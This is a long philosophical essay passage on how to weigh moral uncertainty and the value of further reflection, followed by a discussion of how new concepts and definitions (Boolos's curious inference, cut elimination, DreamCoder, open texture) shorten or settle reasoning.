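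*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), a book about how to act when unsure which moral view is correct, applies this method to the head of a foundation with $10 million to give away. Every $100 she spends on preventing malaria provides one year of healthy human life, and every $100 she spends on a campaign for better farming lets 3,800 hens live for a year outside cages. She is 99% sure that improving the hens' lives does no moral good, and gives a 1% chance to the view that each hen's improved year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. Without further information, she should fund malaria prevention. Learning for certain which view is right would be worth $3.7 million to her. If the philosophical literature were right 90% of the time, consulting it would be worth about $2.3 million, and at 75% about $300,000. At 70% it would be worth nothing, because she would fund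 malaria prevention whatever she read.

So a lot depends on how reliable philosophical arguments are, which is very hard to estimate. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that a person look at how often she has changed her mind after studying ethics, and how much each change affected the value of her decisions. They also report an objection from the philosopher Christian Tarsney, that frequent changes of mind may be a sign of overconfidence rather than of learning. This is a serious objection to the computation view, because Ann would change her mind many times if each argument brought her closer to a fixed verdict, but also if she were on the random walk that Wei Dai describes, in which case the 80% figure has no basis.

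### When reflection might give no verdict

Now suppose Ann thinks there is a 30% chance that reflection would favour the truth, a 20% chance that it would favour the lie, and a 50% chance that it would never favour either. The ratio of truth to lie is still 60 to 40. If reflection would never favour either, neither option is better by her values, so we can give both the same value, say 5 units. The argument is still right 80% of the time when reflection would favour one option, and is equally likely to support either option when it wouldn't.

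Telling the truth now has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5. Following the argument gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5. The argument is now worth 1 unit instead of 2, so if working through it takes 1.5 units of effort, she should no longer do so. If she were certain that there was no verdict, the argument would be worth nothing, however persuasive she found it.

Lukas Gloor, who writes about ethics without objective moral truths, distinguishes two conditions that people often describe as moral uncertainty. A person may be uncertain about her *idealised values*, meaning what she would value if she were wise and fully informed. She can then be right or wrong about what they are. Or her values may be *under-defined*, meaning that her beliefs and psychology don't determine a single set of values. For instance, reflection might lead her to quite different conclusions on different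 occasions. In the first version of the example, Ann is uncertain about her idealised values, and in the second she also suspects that they may be under-defined.

She can ignore the second possibility when choosing between the truth and the lie, because nothing is at stake if her values favour neither option. But it matters when she is deciding how long to think, because thinking takes up her time whether or not there is a verdict to find. Suppose that if there is a verdict, each day of reflection has a 50% chance of revealing it. The first day is worth 1 unit, since she has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 chance of discovering that she should lie, which would gain her 10 units. If she finds nothing that day, the chance that there is no verdict rises from a half to two thirds, and a second day is worth only 0.67 units. After two fruitless days that chance is 80%, and a third day is worth 0.4. If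 losing a day is as bad as losing half a unit, she should stop after the second. This is a generous example, because it assumes that she would recognise a final verdict when she reached one.

Gloor also argues that people who already have firm convictions can lose something by treating every question as open. Suppose Ann is committed to honesty and wants to act on that commitment unless reflection would definitely overturn it. Telling the truth is then worth 10 to her, and lying is worth 0, in the cases where reflection gives no verdict.

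| Ann's situation | Expected value of acting now | Expected value with the argument | What the argument is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection is sure to give a verdict | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Half the time there is no verdict, and then the options are equally good | 5.5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Half the time there is no verdict, and then her commitment to honesty decides | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the last row, she would tell the truth even if the argument supported the lie, so she has no reason to spend an evening on it. For someone with the same doubts about where reflection leads but no commitment to honesty, it would be sensible to keep thinking. Gloor therefore doubts that there is one right moment for everyone to stop reflecting and form convictions. He also doesn't consider under-defined values a defect in themselves. They cause trouble mainly for people who would have reasoned differently had they known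 their values were under-defined, such as someone who put off forming convictions because she expected the correct answer to appear.

### Whether rival moral theories share a scale

Ann's example gives the right choice a value of 10, whichever option is right. MacAskill and colleagues do not think we can take such an assumption for granted. They describe a person who divides her confidence between several moral theories. Each theory assigns every option a degree of *choiceworthiness*, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. When these degrees can be compared across theories, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

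In one of their cases, Susan, a doctor, has a single vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman, Anne, and a chimpanzee, Charlotte. Giving all of it to Anne would provide 50 units of welfare, giving all of it to Charlotte would provide 100, and splitting it would provide 49 for each. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Giving the whole vial to either patient then has an expected value of 50, while splitting it has an expected value of 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5. She should split it, although she knows this is not the best option on either theory.

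The calculation assumes that Anne's welfare is worth the same on both theories. Someone who comes to believe that humans and animals count equally might conclude that animals matter far more than she had thought, or that humans matter far less. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person deciding whether to eat chicken. They suppose that on ordinary morality a human's welfare counts 10,000 times as much as an animal's, and they invent a value for each meal. With their numbers, she should avoid chicken once she is about 0.9% confident in equality if equality means raising animals to the human level, but only once she is about 98.9% confident if it means lowering humans to the animal level.

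Sceptics argue that nothing makes one of these comparisons correct. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by a thousand does not change how it ranks options and gambles, so the size of its unit seems arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues reply that choiceworthiness may be a real quantity like mass. We can make sense of a world in which everything is twice as heavy, even though all comparisons between objects stay the same. They think one theory could similarly be an amplified version of another. This reply requires choiceworthiness to have properties that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, so someone who thinks moral answers follow from her own values cannot use it.

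The computation view suggests another reply. If Ann's values are a single unfinished computation, she is uncertain about the output of one program, not about which of several theories is true. An agent whose goal comes from indirect normativity has the same kind of uncertainty. That agent could calculate an expected value when choosing between the dam and the power station because every possible output was a number on the same scale.

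But the agent had that scale only because somebody stipulated it. Suppose the person whose reflection defines the goal might conclude either that animals matter or that they don't. She would have to assign numbers in each case, and their relative size across the two cases would affect what the agent should do today. Requiring every number to lie between 0 and 1 does not avoid the problem. MacAskill and colleagues compare a theory on which only human lives have value with one on which an animal's life is worth half a human's. Suppose the options are an empty world, a world with 100 humans, and a world with 100 humans and 800 animals. On the natural comparison, the 100 humans are worth 100 on both theories, and adding the animals raises the total to 500 on the second. If we instead make both theories run from 0 to 100, the 100 humans are worth 100 on the first but only 20 on the second, so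 a person who began to care about animals would have to care less about people.

Ann faces the same difficulty. If the lie would be worth 30 units when it is right, and the truth would still be worth 10 when it is right, then the lie has an expected value of 0.4 × 30 = 12 and the truth has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. She should then lie, even though she thinks reflection would probably favour the truth. She cannot work out whether the lie's value should be 10 or 30 from the claim that her verdict is the output of a computation.

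A person's present attitudes may determine how two moral theories compare. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, once proposed comparing two theories through judgements they share, but gave this up because theories can agree about the proportions between several options and still differ in the size of the unit. He now thinks the comparison is often part of what a person has in mind. His example is a student who learns how factory farms work and begins to suspect that they are as bad as cruelty to humans. It doesn't occur to her that cruelty to humans might instead be fairly harmless. The versions of the two theories she is considering therefore already agree about cruelty to humans, so she can compare them.

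This fits the computation view well, because the student's sense of how the theories compare can be part of the specification. But the view then finds a common scale only where a person's attitudes already contain one. If reflection could change those attitudes too, she would need another basis for comparing the possible results. I see no reason to expect every specification to contain one, so the computation view mostly assumes the basis for comparison it was supposed to provide.

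The view is more helpful with another problem that Sepielli raises, about what it means to say that a moral theory has a 35% chance of being true. Such probabilities usually depend on evidence that is easier to get than the answer. But if people can know all basic moral truths by reasoning alone, those truths may seem equally accessible, and then none could serve as evidence for another. Sepielli suspects that some moral knowledge is harder to get than the rest, but he doesn't explain why. On the computation view, it is harder to get because some conclusions take many more steps than others, and Ann can use the conclusions she has already reached to estimate those she hasn't.

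### Whether moral uncertainty should guide action

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, it is unclear how, if at all, standard expected utility theory extends to uncertainty about morality itself. Some philosophers think it should not. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, accepts that taking risks with the facts and taking risks with morality seem analogous, but denies that moral recklessness is itself wrong. A cook who puts a possibly dangerous powder in a cake acts badly even if the powder turns out to be sweetener. But on his view, someone who eats meat while suspecting it may be seriously wrong does nothing wrong unless eating meat really is wrong. Harman (2015) likewise holds that people should do what morality actually requires, however uncertain they are about it.

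Weatherson supports his view by arguing that to avoid moral risks, a person would have to be moved by a wish to avoid wrongdoing as such, which Michael Smith called moral fetishism. A good person helps a stranger because the stranger is in pain, and does not need the further thought that helping is right. Sepielli (2016) denies both that acting on moral uncertainty requires this motive and that the motive is bad. Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, argues that the apparent difference between moral and factual uncertainty comes from particular features of the cases philosophers use to compare them.

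MacAskill and colleagues give a counterexample that directly concerns the value of thinking. Suppose Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self explaining what she concluded after long reflection on how much chimpanzees matter. It seems obvious that she should buy it. Yet on both theories the best option is to keep the $5 and give away the whole vial, to Anne on one theory and to Charlotte on the other. So if Susan should simply do whatever is in fact right, she should never pay for moral advice, and Ann should never spend an evening on an argument. One can accept that conclusion to avoid fetishism, but it is very implausible.

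Ann can give a further reply if her uncertainty is about her own values. Weatherson defends the view that the most important standards for judging action are external to the person acting. But if what Ann should do depends on what she would value after reflection, the standard is not external to her in that way. She is trying to find out how much she cares about honesty and about her uncle's peace of mind, and both concerns already move her. She is more like someone choosing a career without knowing which she would find worthwhile. Few people would call it fetishistic for that person to weigh her uncertainty, or tell her simply to choose whichever career is in fact better for her.

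Part of the objection still applies. If Ann cared about her uncle only because her idealised self might approve, her motive would be at least as strange as the one Weatherson describes, and more self-absorbed. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that a person can care both about doing right and about what makes actions right. Similarly, Ann can care about both her uncle and her own considered verdict.

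The reply also justifies less than a moral theory is usually supposed to. It shows that Ann has reason, by her own standards, to take account of what she might conclude, but not that she will be acting rightly or that nobody could blame her. Sepielli thinks it would be absurd to excuse a Nazi's atrocities because he was very confident in his moral views. Yet if the Nazi's values would survive reflection, Ann's method for weighing her doubts would give him reason to carry on.

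## New definitions that make existing consequences reachable

Philosophers often make progress by introducing new concepts. A defender of the computation view can say that these help Ann reach answers that already follow from the concepts she has, just as many new mathematical concepts only help mathematicians prove things that already followed from their axioms. This is a reply to the objection that if the answers already follow from Ann's concepts, a new concept seems to be either unnecessary or a change of subject.

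Gottlob Frege made a version of this point in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), where he argued that arithmetic follows from logic and definitions alone. Kant had held that people learn nothing new by unpacking a concept. In section 88, Frege replied that Kant had too narrow an idea of definition. In Frege's view, a definition that lists familiar features only uses distinctions we already have, while more fruitful definitions, such as that of a continuous function, draw new ones. He wrote that the consequences of these definitions are contained in them as plants are in seeds, not as beams are in a house, so nobody can tell at a glance what will follow.

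Frege later denied that definitions extend our knowledge, and said they only gather a lot of content under a short word that is easier to handle. The two remarks are compatible if a definition adds nothing to what follows from a theory but greatly changes what a person can work out in a lifetime.

### A definition that proves nothing new

Adding new vocabulary and axioms to a theory produces a *conservative extension* if every sentence in the old vocabulary that follows from the new theory already followed from the old one.

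Two axioms describe an imaginary endless queue: the first person knows a secret, and whenever anyone knows it, so does the person behind them. One can prove that the person 1,024 places behind the first knows the secret by applying the second axiom 1,024 times. For a shorter proof, one can define "two behind" as "behind the person behind" and apply the axiom twice to prove a lemma: if anyone knows the secret, so does the person two behind. Then one defines "four behind" as "two behind the person two behind" and applies the first lemma twice to prove a second. After ten such definitions and 20 steps, the latest lemma covers 1,024 places, and one more step applies it to the first person, so the proof takes 21 steps instead of 1,024. Twenty definitions would shorten a proof of more than a million steps to 41.

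These definitions are conservative. If we replace "four behind" with "behind the person behind the person behind the person behind" wherever it occurs in a proof, we get a long proof in the old vocabulary. An extension that makes further claims about a new term need not be conservative, and may settle questions that the old theory left open.

A philosophical definition can be conservative too. If Ann uses "safe" only as shorthand for "could not easily have been false", calling the driver's belief about the barn unsafe commits her to nothing new. But the word may help her notice that the story about the stopped clock has the same structure.

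### What it costs to do without lemmas

In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed how to turn any proof that uses lemmas, in one of his logical systems, into a proof without them. Using a lemma in this system means applying a rule called *cut*, which lets someone who has proved A, and proved C with the help of A, conclude C. Every formula in a cut-free proof is part of the premises or the conclusion, except that particular terms may replace variables. Cut-free proofs are quite like Frege's house, since all their materials are in view from the start.

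If a proof uses a lemma once, removing the cut moves the lemma's proof to the place where it is needed. If it uses the lemma several times, each use needs its own copy. In the queue, every lemma uses the previous one twice, so removing them all leaves 1,024 applications of the axiom. Lemmas about how far other lemmas reach can shorten proofs much more, because removing one can create new cuts that must also be removed. Each further layer can turn a distance of n into 2ⁿ.

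Around 1980, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed that removing cuts can lengthen a proof by more than any fixed tower of exponentials. A tower of four 2s, 2^(2^(2^2)), is 65,536, and a tower of five is 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits. Orevkov described a series of formulas in which the kth has a proof with cuts whose length grows only in proportion to k, while the cut-free proofs grow like towers whose height increases with k. *The Epsilon Calculus and Herbrand Complexity* stresses that no method of removing cuts could avoid this growth.

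The philosopher George Boolos drew a lesson from this in his 1984 paper "Don't Eliminate Cut". Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, recounts Boolos's example of an inference that can be proved in a few pages using a handful of lemmas. Without lemmas, a proof in a standard system would be too long to write down in the physical universe.

### Boolos's curious inference

In "A Curious Inference" (1987), Boolos went further and described a conclusion that nobody could reach by adding lemmas in the old vocabulary. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos’s Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets out the five premises. With "+ 1" for Boolos's symbol *s*, they are:

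1. f(n, 1) = 1 + 1, for every n.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 1 + 1, for every x.
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)), for every n and x.
4. 1 has the property D.
5. If x has D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. For positive whole numbers x, f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x 2s. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s, and f(5, 5) is much larger.

The direct proof starts from premise 4 and applies premise 5 repeatedly until it reaches f(5, 5). Boolos proved that in the system of a logic textbook by Benson Mates, any proof of the conclusion contains at least f(4, 4) symbols. This is a system of *first-order* logic, in which one can generalise about things but not about their properties. It allows intermediate results, but Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) explain in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* that these don't help enough,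 because the one needed generalises about properties.

Boolos's short proof uses *second-order* logic, which allows such generalisations. Call a property *inductive* if 1 has it and x + 1 has it whenever x does. Let N be the collection of things that have every inductive property. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

1. The number 1 is in N, and whenever x is in N, so is x + 1. Therefore 5 is in N.
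2. By premise 1, f(1, 1) is in N. By premise 2, if f(1, y) is in N, so is f(1, y + 1). So "f(1, y) is in N" is an inductive property of y, and everything in N has it.
3. A similar argument, using premise 3, shows that if f(x, y) is in N for every y in N, the same holds for x + 1. So f(x, y) is in N whenever x and y are, and f(5, 5) is in N.
4. By premises 4 and 5, D is inductive, so everything in N has it. Therefore f(5, 5) has D.

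Nobody has to calculate f(5, 5). Ketland divides a version of the argument into fourteen lemmas, and the proof-checking program Isabelle verifies each one quickly.

The new concept N lets nobody prove anything about f and D that did not already follow. *Lévy-Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀* (2026) explains why: generalisations about properties can enter a proof of a first-order conclusion only through cuts, which can be eliminated, though this can make the proof enormously longer. Not every conservative extension shortens proofs this much. The same paper mentions one, of a weak theory of sets of numbers, that shortens them by at most a polynomial amount, say from n³ symbols to n.

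The definition of N is essentially Frege's definition of a finite whole number, so Boolos's example confirms the remark about seeds with one of Frege's own definitions. The example is also the best evidence that conceptual innovation is compatible with the computation view. If Ann thought about the five premises only in their own vocabulary, she could continue until the end of the universe without reaching a conclusion that follows from them. If someone gave her the concept of N, she could reach it in an afternoon without taking on any new commitments.

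Calling Ann's uncertainty logical then means that more thinking would reduce it, but only if that thinking included inventing concepts. A person's progress may therefore depend much more on which definitions she thinks of than on how long she spends drawing conclusions from the ones she has.

### How much lemmas save in practice

Boolos designed his example to be extreme. Aryal looked for similar reductions in length in about 143,000 proofs from mathlib, a library of machine-checked mathematics by hundreds of contributors, and in several smaller collections. In mathlib, 74% of the intermediate claims inside proofs are used only once, so they organise the argument without shortening it. In every collection, reusing intermediate claims in the best way could halve the length of at most 2.3% of the proofs. But some mathlib proofs contain hundreds of nested claims and would be 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ times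 as long without them.

Aryal also studied proofs by AI systems, including a sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's library. These proofs contain more intermediate claims than mathlib's, but 40% of the proofs would be shorter without their claims, compared with 13% in mathlib. They also obtain only 31% of the saving available from naming repeated pieces, compared with 73% in mathlib. Part of this gap comes from automated tools, which write repetitive pieces that no author can name. Among proofs that don't use such tools, the AI systems' proofs obtain 55% of the saving and mathlib's obtain 86%. Stating more lemmas is evidently not enough to shorten a proof, since a lemma saves space only if the proof uses it often and the lemma's own proof is long.

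These figures probably understate what concepts contribute. Aryal counts two pieces of a proof as a repetition only if they are identical, so a general lemma applied to ten different cases doesn't register as a saving. The measurements also leave the library's definitions in place. Nobody has tried writing mathlib without words like "continuous", and such definitions may account for most of the saving from new concepts. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that philosophical concepts usually work like N. Many of them may only organise what people could have said without them, which is useful to anyone with a limited memory.

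### What a person learns from a deduction

Deduction raises a problem like the paradox of analysis. On a common view, information excludes possibilities. A valid conclusion excludes no possibilities that the premises don't already exclude, so on this view deduction is never informative. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called the lack of a better account "the scandal of deduction", and in the 1960s and 1970s he developed such an account for first-order logic.

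Hintikka started from the fact that people can't always tell which possibilities are genuine. A description of a possible world has a *depth*, which is roughly the number of individuals it relates to one another. Some descriptions of a given depth are obviously contradictory, and others contain contradictions that appear only when someone extends them to a greater depth. *Depth information* counts only consistent descriptions as possibilities, while *surface information* also counts those whose contradictions aren't obvious at the depth considered so far.

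Suppose Ann's premises leave four descriptions that look consistent, and her conclusion is true in only two of them. She then considers one more individual and finds that the other two descriptions contradict themselves, so her conclusion is true in every remaining description. Her surface information has increased, but her depth information has not changed. Something similar happens in geometry when a student draws an extra line through one corner of a triangle to prove that its angles add up to two right angles. No program can determine in general how much depth is enough, because no program can decide for every first-order sentence whether it is consistent.

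In "The Enduring Scandal of Deduction" (2009), Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi pointed out a gap in Hintikka's account. Arguments that depend only on "and", "or", "not" and "if" introduce no individuals, so by his measure they never provide information. But people can plainly learn something from the answer to a puzzle about 100 facts, each of which may be true or false. Such a puzzle has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and most computer scientists doubt that any quick method solves all puzzles of this kind.

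D'Agostino and Floridi distinguish between reasoning from information that a person has and reasoning from information that she temporarily supposes. If Ann knows that her keys are in the drawer or her coat, and that they are not in the drawer, she can conclude that they are in her coat without supposing anything. But if she knows that her uncle came by train or by bus, and that both were late, she has to suppose first that he took the train and then that he didn't, without knowing either, to conclude that he arrived late. Harder arguments require suppositions inside other suppositions. For any fixed limit on this nesting, a quick method can find everything that follows within the limit, but the work increases steeply as the limit rises. A bounded reasoner can therefore gain information from a deduction whose suppositions are nested more deeply than she could manage.

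Both accounts answer the objection that Ann already had whatever followed from her premises. But Hintikka adds individuals and D'Agostino and Floridi add suppositions, so neither was designed to measure how much a new definition would help her. To measure that, we would also need to compare how hard a conclusion is to reach in different vocabularies, and Boolos's example shows how large the difference can be.

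### Programs that invent their own concepts

So far a human has supplied the useful definition. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) tested how much of Boolos's proof automated theorem provers could find on their own. Without help, none of the provers solved the problem. Given definitions of "inductive" and of a second concept (that f(x, y) has every inductive property), three of them found short proofs, and the fastest, E, took 13.8 seconds. When Benzmüller and colleagues combined the two definitions into one, E took about 0.3 seconds and also found the lemmas that Boolos had worked out by hand. These provers mainly search for cut-free proofs, so they had no good way to introduce the definition themselves. In their 2026 account of the example, Benzmüller and colleagues still supply the definition by hand.

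Kevin Ellis and colleagues had already built a system that invents definitions of a simpler kind, which they described in *DreamCoder* (2020). It writes computer programs, and its new concepts are functions that it can use again. It starts with a set of tasks and a library of basic functions, and then repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, using the functions in its library.
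2. It looks for pieces that its solutions share, and turns a piece into a new library function if this shortens the library and the solutions taken together.
3. It trains a neural network to predict which functions a task will need, using tasks it has solved and others it makes up.

In the second step it tries to minimise the combined length of the library and every solution written with that library. Suppose a piece of ten symbols occurs in three programs. Writing it out each time takes 30 symbols. Making it a library function takes ten symbols for the definition, one for the name and one for each use, or 14 in total. Naming a piece of three symbols that occurs twice saves nothing, because it takes six symbols either way. Aryal uses the same arithmetic to decide whether an intermediate claim makes a proof shorter.

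New functions also make the search easier. If a solution takes twelve steps and each step uses one of ten basic functions, there are 10¹² possible sequences. If five new functions shorten the solution to four steps, there are only 15⁴, or 50,625. The program has more options at each step but far fewer steps, and the neural network helps it choose among the options.

DreamCoder learned to sort lists by first building a function that finds the nth largest number, which relied on functions it had invented earlier. Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding the same program by brute-force search, using only the basic functions, would take far longer than the age of the universe. On a set of text-editing problems, DreamCoder's success rate rose from about 4% before learning to about 80% afterwards.

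Later work has mostly kept the compression principle but changed the components. *MathDSL* (2024) used DreamCoder on mathematical problems but replaced its compression step with Stitch, an algorithm that does better in some domains. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program generation methods, still treats DreamCoder as the seminal system for learning libraries. Aryal lists more recent systems that reorganise AI-generated proofs into reusable lemmas, and *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) applies the compression principle to descriptions of events. According to its title, this rediscovers the event semantics of Roger Schank, who in the 1970s proposed a short list of basic actions, such as moving an object or telling someone something. This work is closer to philosophy than sorting lists is, because people use these concepts to understand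 each other.

Everything in DreamCoder's library is a combination of basic functions, so anyone could write its programs using only the basic functions. The new functions are conservative in the same way as "four behind". They show that a bounded reasoner can acquire useful concepts by noticing what its successful solutions have in common, without any outside source of ideas.

But the system can compress only solutions it has already found, and nobody could find a solution to Boolos's problem in the old vocabulary. One could give it smaller versions, such as proving that f(3, 3), which is 16, has D. It might then discover that D can pass from x to x + 2 and from x to x + 4, as in the queue. N doesn't appear in those proofs, because counting to 16 doesn't require considering all inductive properties. To find N by compression, the system would first have to come across it in another problem.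 Frege, at least, arrived at his definition by asking what numbers are, not by trying to shorten a proof.

### Philosophy as a search for good decompositions

Thane Ruthenis's essay on the AI Impacts site applies a similar idea to philosophy as a whole. He thinks philosophers look for an *ontology* of some domain, a set of concepts that is compact, accurate and comprehensive. Concepts are compact if predicting with them takes much less computation than predicting from a full description. They are accurate if the predictions are roughly right, and comprehensive if the same concepts work for nearly everything in the domain. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance, phlogiston. But metals gain weight when they burn, so chemists had to keep adjusting the concept to fit each experiment, giving phlogiston negative weight in metals and positive weight in other materials.

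Ruthenis borrows a tentative formal definition from the researcher John Wentworth. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be detailed facts about a domain, and let H be a summary of them. H is a good summary if the details are approximately independent of each other once H is known:

> P(L₁, L₂, … | H) ≈ P(L₁ | H) × P(L₂ | H) × …

For example, the parts of a spinning gear move in closely related ways, but someone who knows how the gear is turning learns almost nothing more about one part's movement from another's.

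Ann's verdicts on stories about knowledge also illustrate this. Suppose her concept of knowledge is equally likely to exclude luck or allow it. She denies knowledge in 90% of lucky cases if it excludes luck and in 10% if it allows luck, and her slips are independent. The probability that she denies knowledge in any one lucky case is 0.5. The probability that she denies it in two is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, well above the 0.25 we would expect if the verdicts were unrelated. Once we know whether her concept excludes luck, learning one verdict doesn't help us predict the other, so "excludes luck" is a good summary of her verdicts.

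Ruthenis contrasts finding H with using it. Someone who already has the concepts of economics can trace the effects of a local election on world trade, which may be difficult but uses a known method. Finding those concepts seems to take many examples and a lot of trial and error, and he thinks it usually takes more computation. His evidence is that whole fields spend years developing a framework that one competent person can then apply. This description seems right, but it doesn't show how much of the work goes into finding concepts and how much into testing them.

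Ruthenis's proposal and DreamCoder both favour concepts that give short descriptions, but a DreamCoder function reproduces the original piece of program exactly, while one of Ruthenis's ontologies leaves details out. Adopting such an ontology means assuming that the omitted details don't matter much. That assumption can be false, as it was for phlogiston, so the new concept adds a new claim and may not be a conservative addition. His account covers much of what philosophers have done for the sciences, but it gives weaker support to the view that philosophers were only drawing out what people were already committed to.

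The proposal also assumes that different reasoners would converge on similar concepts. Wentworth hypothesizes that any efficient reasoner who studies part of the world will find approximately the same summary of it, whatever the reasoner's goals. Ruthenis infers that when researchers disagree about the right concepts, as psychologists do about the mind, none of their proposals is correct yet. But they could also disagree because they started with different collections of facts, and he leaves open how to choose L. Someone has to decide which stories are about knowledge, or which acts are candidates for fairness, before anyone can look for the best summary of them.

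### What a logical inductor does without new names

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences in a fixed language, but its traders can be any quick programs, so they can use concepts for which that language has no short name. For example, the trader that bet against lucky believers could recognise luck from a story's code, although none of the sentences it traded needed to mention luck.

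Suppose the deductive process uses first-order logic and a weak arithmetic without induction, so Boolos's short proof is not available. Let the nth sentence state that his five premises imply that f(n, n) has D. All of these sentences are theorems, and a program can write them quickly because each has only a few more symbols than the last. By provability induction, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1. The inductor therefore comes to assign these sentences high probability without having the concept of N.

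This result is striking but of little use to a bounded reasoner. The values of f(1, 1), f(2, 2) and f(3, 3) are 2, 4 and 16, so a trader that bets on the pattern can collect on the first three sentences fairly soon. It can't collect on the fourth until the deductive process finds a proof involving a tower of 65,536 2s. The theorem guarantees nothing about the price of the fifth sentence on any day that people will live to see. Even a high price would not explain why f(5, 5) has D, whereas anyone who follows Boolos's proof can understand why.

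DreamCoder adds its successful inventions to a library that it can use in every later task. A logical inductor has no equivalent step. A trader whose program contains something like the concept of luck may become rich and move prices, but other traders receive only the prices as input. Neither they nor Ann can reuse the part of its program that recognises luck.

Someone could add the name from outside by giving the deductive process second-order logic and the definition of N. In the standard example, a proof of perhaps 20,000 characters would then put the claim about f(5, 5) on the list by day 20,000, instead of after more days than an exponential tower of 65,536 2s. But the logical induction criterion gives no reason to make this change, because a market can satisfy it relative to either process. Whoever adds the definition also has to think of it first.

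## New concepts that settle what the old ones left open

Boolos's concept N helped people reach a conclusion that already followed from his premises. Other new concepts settle questions that previously had no answer. An eighteenth-century mathematician could have known exactly how everyone used the word "polyhedron" and still been unable to tell whether it applied to a picture frame. If many philosophical concepts are like this, philosophers make some of their progress by deciding how their concepts apply. A defender of the computation view then has to show that those decisions also follow from the concepts and values people already had.

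### Whether a picture frame is a polyhedron

Around 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in solids with flat faces. Let V be the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube gives V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and a pyramid with a square base gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. Euler conjectured that the total is 2 for every polyhedron. Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) retells the later history of this conjecture as a conversation in a classroom, where the teacher begins with a proof:

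1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. Remove one face and stretch the rest out flat. There is now one face fewer, so we need to show that the total is 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove triangles from the outside, one at a time. This takes away either an edge and a face, or a corner, two edges and a face. The total again stays the same.
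4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Putting back the missing face makes 2.

The students then think of solids for which the conjecture fails. A picture frame whose front and back each consist of four sloping panels gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside has twice as many corners, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so its total is 4. One star-shaped solid gives −6 if its faces are twelve interlocking five-pointed stars, but 2 if they are the sixty triangles visible from outside.

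Each counterexample breaks a step of the proof that had seemed too obvious to question. For instance, a rubber picture frame with one face removed cannot be stretched flat without overlapping itself. Some students reply that these "monsters" are not really polyhedra. Others want to restrict the theorem to convex solids, although it also holds for many that are not convex, such as an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2). Another response is to accept the counterexamples and look for a more general theorem. Mathematicians eventually found one: the total is 2 − 2h for a solid with h holes through it, provided its surface is in one piece and no face has a hole. The picture frame has one hole, so its total is 0.

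In *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories* (2025), the philosopher Stewart Shapiro argues that before these cases came up, it was not determinate whether a picture frame was a polyhedron. Mathematicians had proved theorems about polyhedra since antiquity without a definition that covered every case. Euclid defined a solid as something with length, breadth and depth, but never used this definition in a proof. Everyone agreed that a polyhedron must have flat faces, but nobody had said what else it needed.

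A defender of the computation view can reply that the theorem about solids without holes and the one about solids with holes are both true, whichever solids people call polyhedra. Mathematicians left only the use of a word undecided, and they could have kept both concepts under different names. This seems right for polyhedra. It is harder to defend for "kind" or "person", because people decide how to act based on whether those words apply. If a hospital must decide whether a patient in an irreversible coma is still a person with a claim to treatment, it can't settle the matter by giving two concepts of a person different names.

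### Open texture

In 1945 Friedrich Waismann introduced the term *open texture* for gaps like this one. On Shapiro's account, a word has open texture if there could be something for which neither people's use of the word nor any other fact determines whether the word applies. Waismann asked what we should say if an animal that had always seemed to be a cat grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. We could call it an extraordinary cat or a member of a new species. *Open Texture and Analyticity* stresses that nothing has yet determined whether the word applies, so the difficulty is not just in finding out.

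Shapiro also quotes a dictionary's example, the word "mother". The woman whose egg became the child was once always the woman who gave birth, and the word fitted her. Now they can be two women, and a third may bring the child up. The dictionary's author thinks there is no point in asking which of them is the *real* mother, since the word never had to distinguish them. Cases of open texture like this usually arise without warning, from a new technology or a philosopher's thought experiment, whereas anyone can foresee a borderline heap by imagining a heap that loses one grain at a time.

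Waismann believed that mathematical terms have no open texture. Shapiro thinks that many of them had it until somebody defined them precisely, and his main example is "computable". In the early 1930s it was unclear whether a function counted as computable if nobody could ever work out its values in practice. It was also unclear how the term applied to functions that have no value for some inputs. Suppose that h(n) is the number of steps the nth computer program takes before it halts, and has no value if the program runs forever. On the standard definition, h is computable, because we can run the program, count its steps, and report the number if it halts. Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley objected in 2013 that a function is computable only if an algorithm also reports when there is no value. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so on their definition h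 is not computable.

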